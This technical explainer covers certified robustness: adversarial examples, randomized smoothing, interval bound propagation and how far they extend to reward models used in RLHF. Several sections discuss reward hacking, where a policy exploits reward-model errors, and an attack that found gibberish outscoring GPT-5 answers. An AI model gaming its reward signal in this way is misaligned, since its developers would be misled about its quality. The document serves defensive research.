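# Certified robustness radii and why they do not give guarantees for reward models

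## What a certificate says and what a reward model is asked to do

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a trained model gives the same output for a particular input and every other input within a stated distance of it. Researchers developed certificates mainly for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. A reward model instead takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. It is one kind of grader, meaning any system that scores or judges outputs. Developers use the number to train another model, called the policy, which is usually a chatbot. A policy trained hard this way often ends up exploiting the reward model's errors, so a proof about the reward model's behaviour would be useful.

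### Adversarial examples and the defences that failed

Researchers became interested in such proofs because they found, from about 2013, that they could change an image classifier's answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives the standard example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A model correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then gives the label "guacamole", with 99% confidence, to a copy that looks the same to people. The altered copy is called an adversarial example. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition. For a classifier f and an input x with true label y, an adversarial example is an input x' such that the distance ‖x' − x‖ is small and f(x') ≠ y.

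An attacker can make an adversarial example with the same calculation used to train the network. Training adjusts the network's weights, step by step, in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture's pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that tiny shifts do so much damage because their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every value by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, changes the sum by εmn. The sum therefore changes more for a larger picture, even though each value still moves by only ε. Random noise of the same size has almost no such effect,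 because the changes it makes to the sum mostly cancel. In their experiments on handwritten digits, one kind of network misread 89.4% of adversarial digits after ordinary training, between 86% and 90% after training with random noise, and 17.9% after training on adversarial digits.

Adversarial training is still the most widely used defence. Most of its rivals fared badly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference, all of which were claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker, which made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them. One common design put a cleaning filter with no usable gradient in front of the classifier. Since the filter returned nearly the same picture it received,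 the paper's attack ran it as normal but treated it as doing nothing when computing the gradient. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

Researchers then began routinely testing each defence against attacks built specially for it, but this did not help much. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen of the newer defences they tried, almost all of which had been through such tests. In his talk, Carlini demonstrates an attack on a defence from a leading security conference. The defence's accuracy had gone up under its designers' own attack. Carlini reversed that attack's direction with a one-character edit, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

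The problem remains open. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under a standard battery of attacks. The best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. Larger and more general models are also vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques more than a decade old to mislead GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial systems that interpret images.

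Athalye and colleagues point to an asymmetry behind this record: one successful attack defeats a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Failed attacks cannot show this, however many there are, but a proof can. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, offered one explicitly as a way to end the arms race. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, they proved that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, can push the test error above 35%. That error rate is very poor for digits, since the standard network that Athalye and colleagues used gets 99.3% of them right, but the bound also holds for any future attack within the limit.

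### Norm balls, certified radius and the accuracy measures

"Within the limit" needs a definition of distance, and two are common. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance r of a given x:

B(x, r) = { x' : ‖x' − x‖ ≤ r }

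Goodfellow and colleagues used ℓ∞ because digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that, even if every pixel changes at once. An ℓ2 ball allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by the full 255 steps, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8.

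A radius means little without its norm, because balls in different norms have different shapes. The CIFAR-10 benchmarks that Bunzel surveys use an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 ball.

A certificate for a linear classifier can be computed by hand. A classifier that answers "yes" when w·x + b is positive, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, gives the input x = (3, 4) a score of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, whose magnitude is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ = 5‖δ‖₂. The answer therefore stays "yes" for every change with ℓ2 length below 20/5 = 4. Under ℓ∞, the worst change of size r lowers both coordinates by r and the score by 7r, so the answer stays "yes" for any r below 20/7, about 2.86.

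This shortcut does not work for deep networks. Exact methods, which determine whether any input in the ball changes the answer, had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks when Cohen and colleagues surveyed them. Conservative methods scale better. They never certify a ball that contains an input with a different answer, but they may fail to certify a ball that is safe. Interval bounds work this way, and so does randomized smoothing, apart from a small, stated chance of error. The certified radius at an input is the radius of the largest ball around it that a method can certify. It therefore depends on the method as well as the model, and the nearest input with a different answer may lie well beyond it.

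Papers report averages over a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The definition requires correctness because a classifier can earn certificates without being accurate. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a useless classifier that earns a certificate everywhere because it gives the same answer to every input.

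One of Cohen and colleagues' models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The 49% is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under any attack within that radius, whereas accuracy measured under a particular attack, such as the 75.28% in Bunzel's survey, is an upper bound because a better attack could lower it.

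### The general form of a certificate

All these results have the same logical shape:

for every x' in S(x), property P holds.

Before proving anything, one has to choose an input x, a perturbation set S(x) of altered inputs x' around it, and a property P. Cohen and colleagues take x to be a single test photograph, S(x) to be an ℓ2 ball around it, and P to be the statement that x' and x have the same predicted class. Raghunathan and colleagues instead take P to be an upper limit on the error that an attack can cause.

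A certificate can be valid even when the input, the ball and the property P are poorly chosen. Each photograph needs its own certificate, because a certificate for one gives no information about another. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that researchers adopted the ball as a proxy for visual similarity, because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. They describe robustness inside the ball as necessary but not sufficient. P requires only that the class stay the same, so Cullen and colleagues' constant classifier satisfies it even when the class is wrong.

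### How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model learns from comparisons. In the standard procedure, which Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out, a language model writes two responses to a prompt q and a human annotator picks the better one. Write a⁺ for the preferred response, a⁻ for the rejected one and r(q, a) for the score that the reward model gives to response a. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns a difference in scores into a probability that the annotator prefers a⁺:

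Pr(a⁺ preferred to a⁻) = σ( r(q, a⁺) − r(q, a⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

L = −E[ log σ( r(q, a⁺) − r(q, a⁻) ) ]

where E is the average over the collected comparisons. Two features of this loss bear on any later guarantee. Only differences count: adding 100 to every score leaves L unchanged, so a score has no meaning by itself, and a promise that it will move by "at most 1" means something only relative to the gaps between responses. And the comparisons come from responses that the language model wrote before the next stage of training. On text of a kind that it never produced, the loss puts no direct pressure on the scores at all.

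The next stage optimises the policy π against the finished reward model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

J = E[ r(q, a) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here the average is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the policy's starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Best-of-n is a simpler alternative that leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

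Ono and colleagues built a certificate for one step of this process, and it shows how much freedom the general form allows. Their version of reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it scores above the average of a group of responses to the same prompt, and less likely if it scores below. They hold the responses fixed and let the reward model's weights vary within an ℓ2 ball. Their property P is that a response stays on the same side of the average. A large radius means that small changes to the weights won't reverse the direction of the update, though that direction may have been wrong to begin with.

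### Reward hacking, and the comparison with an attacker

Reward hacking happens when a policy raises its score from the reward model while true quality stalls or falls. It can happen without anyone intending it, because the score is a proxy for what people want. Wherever the reward model overrates some kind of response, producing more of that kind raises J. Excessive length is a familiar example, since many reward models score longer answers higher whether or not they are better.

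The policy's training looks much like the attack on the cat photograph. Both search over the inputs of a learned function, and both end up at inputs where the function is wrong. The attacker knows the true label and looks for errors deliberately, while the policy's training only follows the score, which leads it to undeserved high scores as readily as to deserved ones. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that when a reward model supplies the training signal, exploiting it is part of the policy's training objective, and the "adversary" may simply be gradient descent. The essay rates the incentive to exploit as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and low for imitation learning, where a model only copies demonstrations and has little to gain from exploiting errors.

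Experiments support the likeness. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to attack a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. They found gibberish that the model scored above GPT-5's answers, although it gave random strings of tokens low scores. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same pattern with digits, where random noise barely affected classification but directed changes ruined it. Because the attack on the reward model was deliberate, it doesn't show how often ordinary training ends up at such outputs, but it does show that they exist and that a search guided only by the score can find them.

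The likeness is imperfect because an image attacker starts from a particular picture and must stay inside a ball around it, while a policy starts from a prompt and writes the whole response. The KL penalty discourages drift on average but doesn't limit how far any single response can drift. Even so, a certificate holds against every search within its set, whether a person or a training algorithm conducts it, and someone training a policy against a fallible grader would want that kind of assurance. The remaining question is whether researchers can extend their proofs for classifiers to graders.

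## Computing a certificate by randomized smoothing

Unlike other ways of computing a certificate, randomized smoothing uses only the model's outputs, so it works on a network of any size or design, including one behind a commercial interface. The certificate applies to a smoothed version of the model, which answers by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and not to the original model. The method predates Cohen and colleagues, but they proved the exact radius that follows from a given vote, and most later work uses their procedure.

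### From a vote to a radius

Call the original model f, the base classifier. To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier g adds random noise to every value in x, runs f on the result, and repeats this with fresh noise. Its answer is the class that f returns most often:

g(x) = the class c that maximises Pr( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

N(0, σ²I) means that each value in the input gets an independent draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. From here on, σ is this noise level, not the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula.

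Suppose f returns the top class A with probability p_A under the noise, and the runner-up B with probability p_B. The theorem is that g returns A at x + δ for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so the formula shortens to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 0.5, p_A = 97.7% gives a radius of about 1.

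The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and noise with σ = 0.5 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 194. But the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5 along any one direction, including the one an attacker picks, and the certified radius is on that smaller scale.

### Why the vote implies a radius

The two-class proof bounds how small A's share of the noisy copies can become when an attacker moves x by δ, which shifts all the noisy copies by δ too. The vote shows only that f outputs A on at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, so the bound has to hold for the worst classifier that could have produced that vote.

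The worst classifier f gives A a share of p_A in the original cloud and the smallest possible share in the shifted one. It does this by answering A at the points where the original cloud is densest relative to the shifted cloud. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of δ. The worst classifier is therefore linear, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and answers A on the near side and B on the far side. The argument closely follows the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best test for telling two distributions apart.

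For A to have a share of p_A, the boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving x towards it by ‖δ‖₂ leaves A with a share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

For the worst-case classifier, A's share of the vote after a shift δ stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other classifier with the same vote at the original input keeps at least as large a share for A, so the radius holds for all of them. With more than two classes, A's share can fall while B's rises, and the general formula gives the smallest distance at which the two shares could be equal.

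Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight. For any δ longer than R, some classifier matches the observed probabilities but has a smoothed version that changes its answer at x + δ. Someone who knows only p_A and p_B cannot rule that classifier out, so they cannot certify any set that contains the ball and extends beyond it. For a linear base classifier, R is the true distance to the boundary, which is 4 in the earlier example with w = (3, 4). A deep network's smoothed version may be robust well beyond R, but showing that takes more information than p_A and p_B.

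### Estimating the vote by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent class as the guess for A.
2. Run f on a large fresh batch, usually 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from the count, using the Clopper-Pearson method, which is exact for yes-or-no counts.
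4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The procedure uses a fresh batch to estimate the winning class's share because reusing the first votes would tend to overestimate the share of a class that won partly by luck. The confidence bound makes the certificate probabilistic. With the usual setting α = 0.001, the probability that a run returns a false radius is at most 0.1% for any f. That risk is small for one photograph, but over 1,000 independent certificates, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 63%. Someone who certifies many outputs therefore needs a smaller α.

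If σ = 0.5 and 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies get class A, the observed share is 99%, but the lower bound on the true share at α = 0.001 is about 98.7%. Φ⁻¹ of that bound is about 2.21, and multiplying by σ gives a certified radius of about 1.1. If the true share were known to be 99%, the radius would be 1.16.

Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. If the true share is p, the chance that n votes all go to A is pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives the best lower bound that a unanimous vote can support, α^(1/n), and hence a maximum radius of

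R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) )

At α = 0.001, the largest radius the procedure can certify is about 3.2σ with 10,000 samples and 3.8σ with 100,000. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the limit is about 1.9, even for the linear classifier whose true radius is 4.

The total must include every noisy copy, even those the system discards. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies classifiers that discard some noisy inputs, for example those on which the model has low confidence. Suppose a filter discards nine copies in ten and class A wins 90% of the rest. A's share of all the copies is only 9%, and the proof applies to that share. In the paper's simplest counterexample, the ordinary formula applied to the surviving votes gives a radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at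 a distance of 0.1. The paper corrects the certificate by dividing by the number of copies drawn, not the number kept, which gives exactly 0.1 in the counterexample. It also reports actual label changes within the radii claimed for a published filter. The ordinary formula remains valid if the retained inputs form a convex set, but for an arbitrary filter the surviving votes alone cannot certify any positive radius.

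### Abstention, noise level and cost

The smoothed classifier can also abstain when it only has to give an answer, because it withholds the answer unless a statistical test shows that the top class is clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' model abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Abstention is more common in certification. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues report a rate of 29.5% for the earlier paper's best CIFAR-10 model at a radius of 1, and 5.8% for their own model, which they trained on adversarial examples made for the smoothed classifier. An attacker can exploit abstention by moving an input to just inside the certified radius, where the true majority is still A but the vote is too close for the test to confirm it. If a reward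 model abstained, the response would have no usable score, and the developer would need a rule for what the policy receives.

A larger noise level σ gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it makes the noisy copies harder to classify. To certify a radius of 1 with σ = 0.25, f would have to return the same class on 99.997% of the copies, which is more than 100,000 samples can establish. The required share falls to 97.7% with σ = 0.5 and to 84% with σ = 1. Since the theorem assumes that σ does not change with x, the developer has to choose one level for all inputs. Cohen and colleagues got the highest certified accuracy with σ = 0.25 at a radius of 0.5 and with σ = 1.0 at a radius of 3, but clean accuracy was much lower with σ = 1.0.

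Each noisy copy requires a full run of the network. Cohen and colleagues spent 110 seconds on each ImageNet certificate. *RRISE* (2026) notes that this amounts to more than 1,500 GPU-hours for the 50,000 images in the standard validation set. An answer without a certificate takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. Reinforcement learning can easily involve a million scored responses, and certifying each with 10,000 copies would take ten billion runs of the reward model. A developer might instead use votes over fewer copies during training and certify only selected outputs.

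*RRISE* reduces the computation by training a second network to predict the result of the vote. A conformal calibration step then corrects the predicted radii so that they are valid with high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also replaces the full computation with a proxy and gives "marginal" guarantees, which hold on average over inputs rather than for each input. The standard theory behind *RRISE*'s conformal calibration assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration set. That is reasonable for a fixed stream of photographs, but a policy in training keeps changing the responses that the reward model sees, so the developer would have to recalibrate or give up the guarantee. The original sampling procedure avoids this problem because it makes no assumption about where x came from.

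### Denoising before classification

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it gives a useful radius only if f classifies noisy inputs consistently. Ordinary networks do not, because they are not trained on such inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out that this weakens the method's main advantage, since a developer with a finished model has to train it again.

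Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a second network in front of the classifier to remove the noise. If D is the denoiser, the base classifier becomes f(D(x + ε)), and the rest of the procedure stays the same. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, this raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet model from 4% to 33%. Denoisers trained to preserve the classifier's answer worked better than those trained only to restore the pixels. When they had no access to the classifier's internals, they trained the denoiser against substitute models, and it still worked on commercial image services.

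Putting a denoiser in front of a classifier resembles the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, but this denoiser only has to remove random Gaussian noise, not the attacker's change. The proof treats the denoiser and classifier together as one arbitrary function, so a bad denoiser makes the vote less decisive and the radius smaller but cannot make the certificate false. The certificate applies only to the smoothed combination of the two, and the original classifier used alone is as vulnerable as before.

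Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the remaining training step by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it gradually, so its developers have already trained it to denoise at many noise levels. At step t of its schedule it expects an image of the form

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · N(0, I)

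where α_t falls as the noise grows. Smoothing produces x + N(0, σ²I) instead. To match the two, they pick the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ² and multiply the noisy image by √α_t. For σ = 0.5, measured on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, α_t is 0.8. They then apply the denoiser once instead of running the usual sequence of small steps. The single step was faster and gave more accurate classification. They suggest that repeated steps add fresh noise and leave the diffusion model to invent details that the classifier then relies on. Denoising and classifying an ImageNet image still took 1.5 seconds, and they used 10,000 noisy copies for each certificate.

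The denoiser's errors affect the classifier's input. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoised image equals x plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. More noise therefore moves the result further from the images the classifier was trained on. They trained the classifier on the noise it handled worst, which improved certified accuracy on all three of their benchmarks. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, instead steer the denoising towards the original image over many steps. They limit how much information about that image the steps use in total, and the radius formula stays the same. Their method produces more detailed images, but the detail is sometimes wrong, and a blurry dog can come out as a sharp cat. Similarly, a grader that judged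 denoised responses might score something that the policy did not write. Shpilevskiy and colleagues still describe smoothing as able to certify only small attacks, and as reducing accuracy.

### Smoothing a score or a preference

A reward model returns a number, so its certificate has to limit how far the number can move. The 2019 paper by Salman and colleagues contains what is needed. Let h be any function that returns a score between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be its average over noisy copies of x. They prove that Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ when x moves by δ. In terms of the score itself:

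Φ( Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ) ≤ ĥ(x + δ) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) + ‖δ‖₂/σ )

The proof bounds how steeply ĥ can change at a point where its value is p. The steepest case is again a flat boundary, with h equal to 1 on one side and 0 on the other, and Φ⁻¹(ĥ) then changes at a rate of exactly 1/σ. The classification theorem is the special case in which h is 1 wherever f outputs A and 0 elsewhere, so that ĥ is A's share of the vote.

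The limits are wide. With σ = 0.5 and a smoothed score of 0.60, Φ⁻¹(0.60) is about 0.25. At an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, this value can move by 1 in either direction, so the new score can lie anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.90. At a distance of 0.1, the range is about 0.52 to 0.68. More noise would narrow both ranges but would also blur the distinctions the reward model is supposed to draw. Estimating the smoothed score from samples adds further error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, 10,000 noisy copies determine the score to within about 0.02 at α = 0.001.

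The score must be bounded, or one noisy copy with an enormous score could move the average by any amount. Raw reward model scores have no fixed range, so a developer would have to compress them into one, which would shrink the differences among very high scores.

The Bradley-Terry probability already lies between 0 and 1, so a developer can smooth it by treating the pair of responses as a single input and adding noise to both. Alternatively, each noisy copy of the pair can count as a vote for "first" or "second", which makes the comparison a two-class decision with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the first response wins at least 90% of the votes at σ = 0.5, the preference holds for any change to the pair with a combined ℓ2 length below 0.64.

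If the reward model scores the responses separately, the order of the two smoothed scores s₁ > s₂ is safe as long as each response moves by less than

(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(s₁) − Φ⁻¹(s₂) )

For scores of 0.8 and 0.6 at σ = 0.5, this is about 0.15. These certificates apply to the smoothed grader, so the developer has to use that grader when training or selecting outputs. They also require inputs to which Gaussian noise can be added, such as pixels or the vectors that a language model computes from words. Gaussian noise can't be added to the words themselves, so some methods for text hide words at random instead.

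### The limits set by dimension

The radius formula does not contain d, the number of values in the input, but converting the radius to another norm can depend on d. Changing every value by r produces a change of ℓ2 length r√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R gives an ℓ∞ certificate of only R/√d. For the 224 by 224 photograph, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0026, or 0.66 of one grey level out of 255. This ℓ∞ ball therefore contains no 8-bit image other than the original, although the ℓ2 ball does.

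Certifying the CIFAR-10 benchmark's ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on a photograph of this size would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 unanimous votes, that radius requires σ of at least 3.2, which is more than three times the full range of a pixel.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. The ℓp norm adds up the p-th powers of the absolute changes and takes the p-th root, and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows. Two papers from 2020 largely ruled out finding suitable noise for p > 2. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered noise that draws each value independently from the same symmetric distribution. They proved that for p > 2, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks with the dimension d at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞.

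Their argument uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of the input's values. Independent noise partly cancels, so the sum spreads by only about σ√d. An attacker who adds r to every value shifts the sum by rd, which exceeds the spread once r is around σ/√d. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by the same build-up of small changes. For the photograph above, with σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99% to 1%, the bound is about 2.3 grey levels. Gaussian noise certifies about 0.76, so another distribution could improve on it by at most a factor of three. Among generalised Gaussian distributions, Kumar and colleagues show that plain Gaussian noise is the best choice up to a constant factor. Uniform noise does worse as dimension grows.

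Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence. A noise distribution that protects every possible base classifier must look almost the same after any shift the attacker may make, since otherwise some classifier could detect the shift. They prove that for ℓ∞ this forces the noise variance to grow in proportion to d. If the certificate must cover changes of 8 grey levels whenever the top class leads by more than 50 percentage points, their bound requires noise of at least 155 grey levels per value on average for the 224 by 224 photograph. Gaussian smoothing would need about 4,600. They conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞. This refers to how fast the noise must grow with d, and their bound does not settle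 whether another distribution could work with up to about thirty times less noise than Gaussian smoothing.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) says that large inputs also suffer under ℓ2, and cites an upper bound on the ℓ2 radius that falls as 1/√d. But the bound also contains a factor for the overall size of the noise, which grows as √d when σ is fixed, so the two cancel and leave a limit of about 5σ in any dimension. The paper's plot of the decline sets σ = 1/√d, so the noise level shrinks as the image grows.

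Cohen and colleagues argue instead that larger images can tolerate more noise. Quadrupling the resolution in each direction replaces every pixel with sixteen, and averaging those sixteen cuts the noise by a factor of four. Averaging can therefore offset noise that grows as √d, the rate Blum and colleagues' theorem requires. This works only because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. A longer response also has more dimensions, but its additional words mostly don't repeat the earlier ones, so averaging should help a text grader less.

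Later attempts to loosen these limits mostly add information beyond the vote, which the tightness theorem makes necessary if the smoothed classifier stays the same. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that using the smoothed classifier's gradient gives larger radii. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that this gain was small in practice and required many samples, so they instead hold a second vote under a different noise distribution. Knowing both results rules out many of the worst-case classifiers. They prove an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large d, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ regardless of d. This bound assumes that the base classifier makes no errors on noise below a certain size. The certificates themselves don't depend on that assumption, because they are computed from the two measured votes,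 but the predicted growth with dimension does. With 100,000 samples, their radii were consistently larger than those from the standard method, and larger samples brought the growth closer to the theory.

Xia and colleagues change the smoothed classifier instead. They split an image into two smaller ones by taking alternate pixels, smooth each half separately and add the two sets of votes. If each half gets the same vote share as the whole image, the radius grows by a factor of √2, because an attacker has to change both halves. The gain therefore depends on how accurately a classifier can label an image from half its pixels.

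## Computing a certificate by interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a certificate from the network's weights, without sampling. It starts with a range for each input value, calculates each layer's ranges from those of the layer before, and finishes with a range for each output. If the correct class scores highest throughout those output ranges, no input in the perturbation set can change the answer. According to *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), this takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. However, the ranges are far too wide unless developers have trained the network to keep them narrow.

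### From input ranges to a margin

IBP suits the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, in which each input value can change independently by up to ε. Each value therefore lies in an interval of half-width ε centred on its original value. (From here on, ε is this radius, not the noise in smoothing.)

A typical network alternates linear layers, which take weighted sums, with a simple function such as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into 0. If the intervals entering a linear layer have centres μ and half-widths ρ, the intervals leaving it have

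centre = Wμ + b, half-width = |W|ρ

where W holds the layer's weights, b its constants, and |W| is W without its minus signs. The half-widths add up because, in the worst case, every value moves in the direction that pushes the sum furthest. For the earlier linear classifier with w = (3, 4), the half-width is 7ε and IBP finds the true ℓ∞ radius of 20/7, because it is exact for a single linear layer.

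ReLU never falls as its input rises, so applying it to the two endpoints gives the new interval: [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3]. At the output, the worst case gives the correct class y its lowest possible score and every other class its highest:

worst-case margin = lower(z_y) − max over j ≠ y of upper(z_j)

A positive margin is a certificate. Gowal and colleagues tighten the margin by computing the difference between two scores inside the last layer, where contributions common to both can cancel. A reward model has only one output, so its final interval bounds the score directly.

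IBP can also start from an ℓ2 ball, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. The interval for each first-layer output then has a half-width equal to the ball's radius times the ℓ2 norm of that output's weights, and the later layers work as before.

### Why the intervals are too wide

Let x be an input near 1, and let the correct class lead its rival by

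y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5

The two units cancel, so y is always 0.5. With ε = 0.3, each unit has the interval [0.7, 1.3]. IBP subtracts these intervals as if the units varied independently and gets [−0.6, 0.6], so its bound on y is [−0.1, 1.1]. Certification fails because this bound includes negative values. With ε = 0.2, the bound is [0.1, 0.9] and certification succeeds. IBP can certify only radii below 0.25 here, although no change to x would alter the answer.

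For y to reach −0.1, one unit would have to equal 0.7 while the other equalled 1.3. That cannot happen, because both are functions of the same x and move together. IBP records a separate interval for each unit and discards the relation between them.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) calculates this loss for networks with only linear layers. With two layers, the true half-widths of the outputs are |W₂W₁|ε, whereas IBP gives |W₂||W₁|ε. Near x = 1, the example is such a network, with weights of 1 and 1 in the first layer and 1 and −1 in the second, so the true half-width is 0 and IBP gives 2ε. For random weights, the ratio of the true half-width to IBP's, which the paper calls tightness, is about 0.056 when the middle layer has 500 units, and it falls exponentially with depth.

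Long inputs can cause the same problem. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies models that read text one token at a time and update a fixed-size state. In one example, each step rotates a two-number state and shrinks it by about 15%. Intervals describe an upright box, so IBP must enclose each rotated box in a larger upright one. The true state never gets further than about 4.7ε from its starting point, but IBP's half-width is about 93ε after 20 tokens and more than 22,000ε after 50. The problem disappears in Mamba and similar models, where each step multiplies every state value by a non-negative number and adds another number to it. In these models, the intervals lose precision only when calculating those two numbers. Most reward models are transformers, though, which work differently.

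### Training a network for the bound

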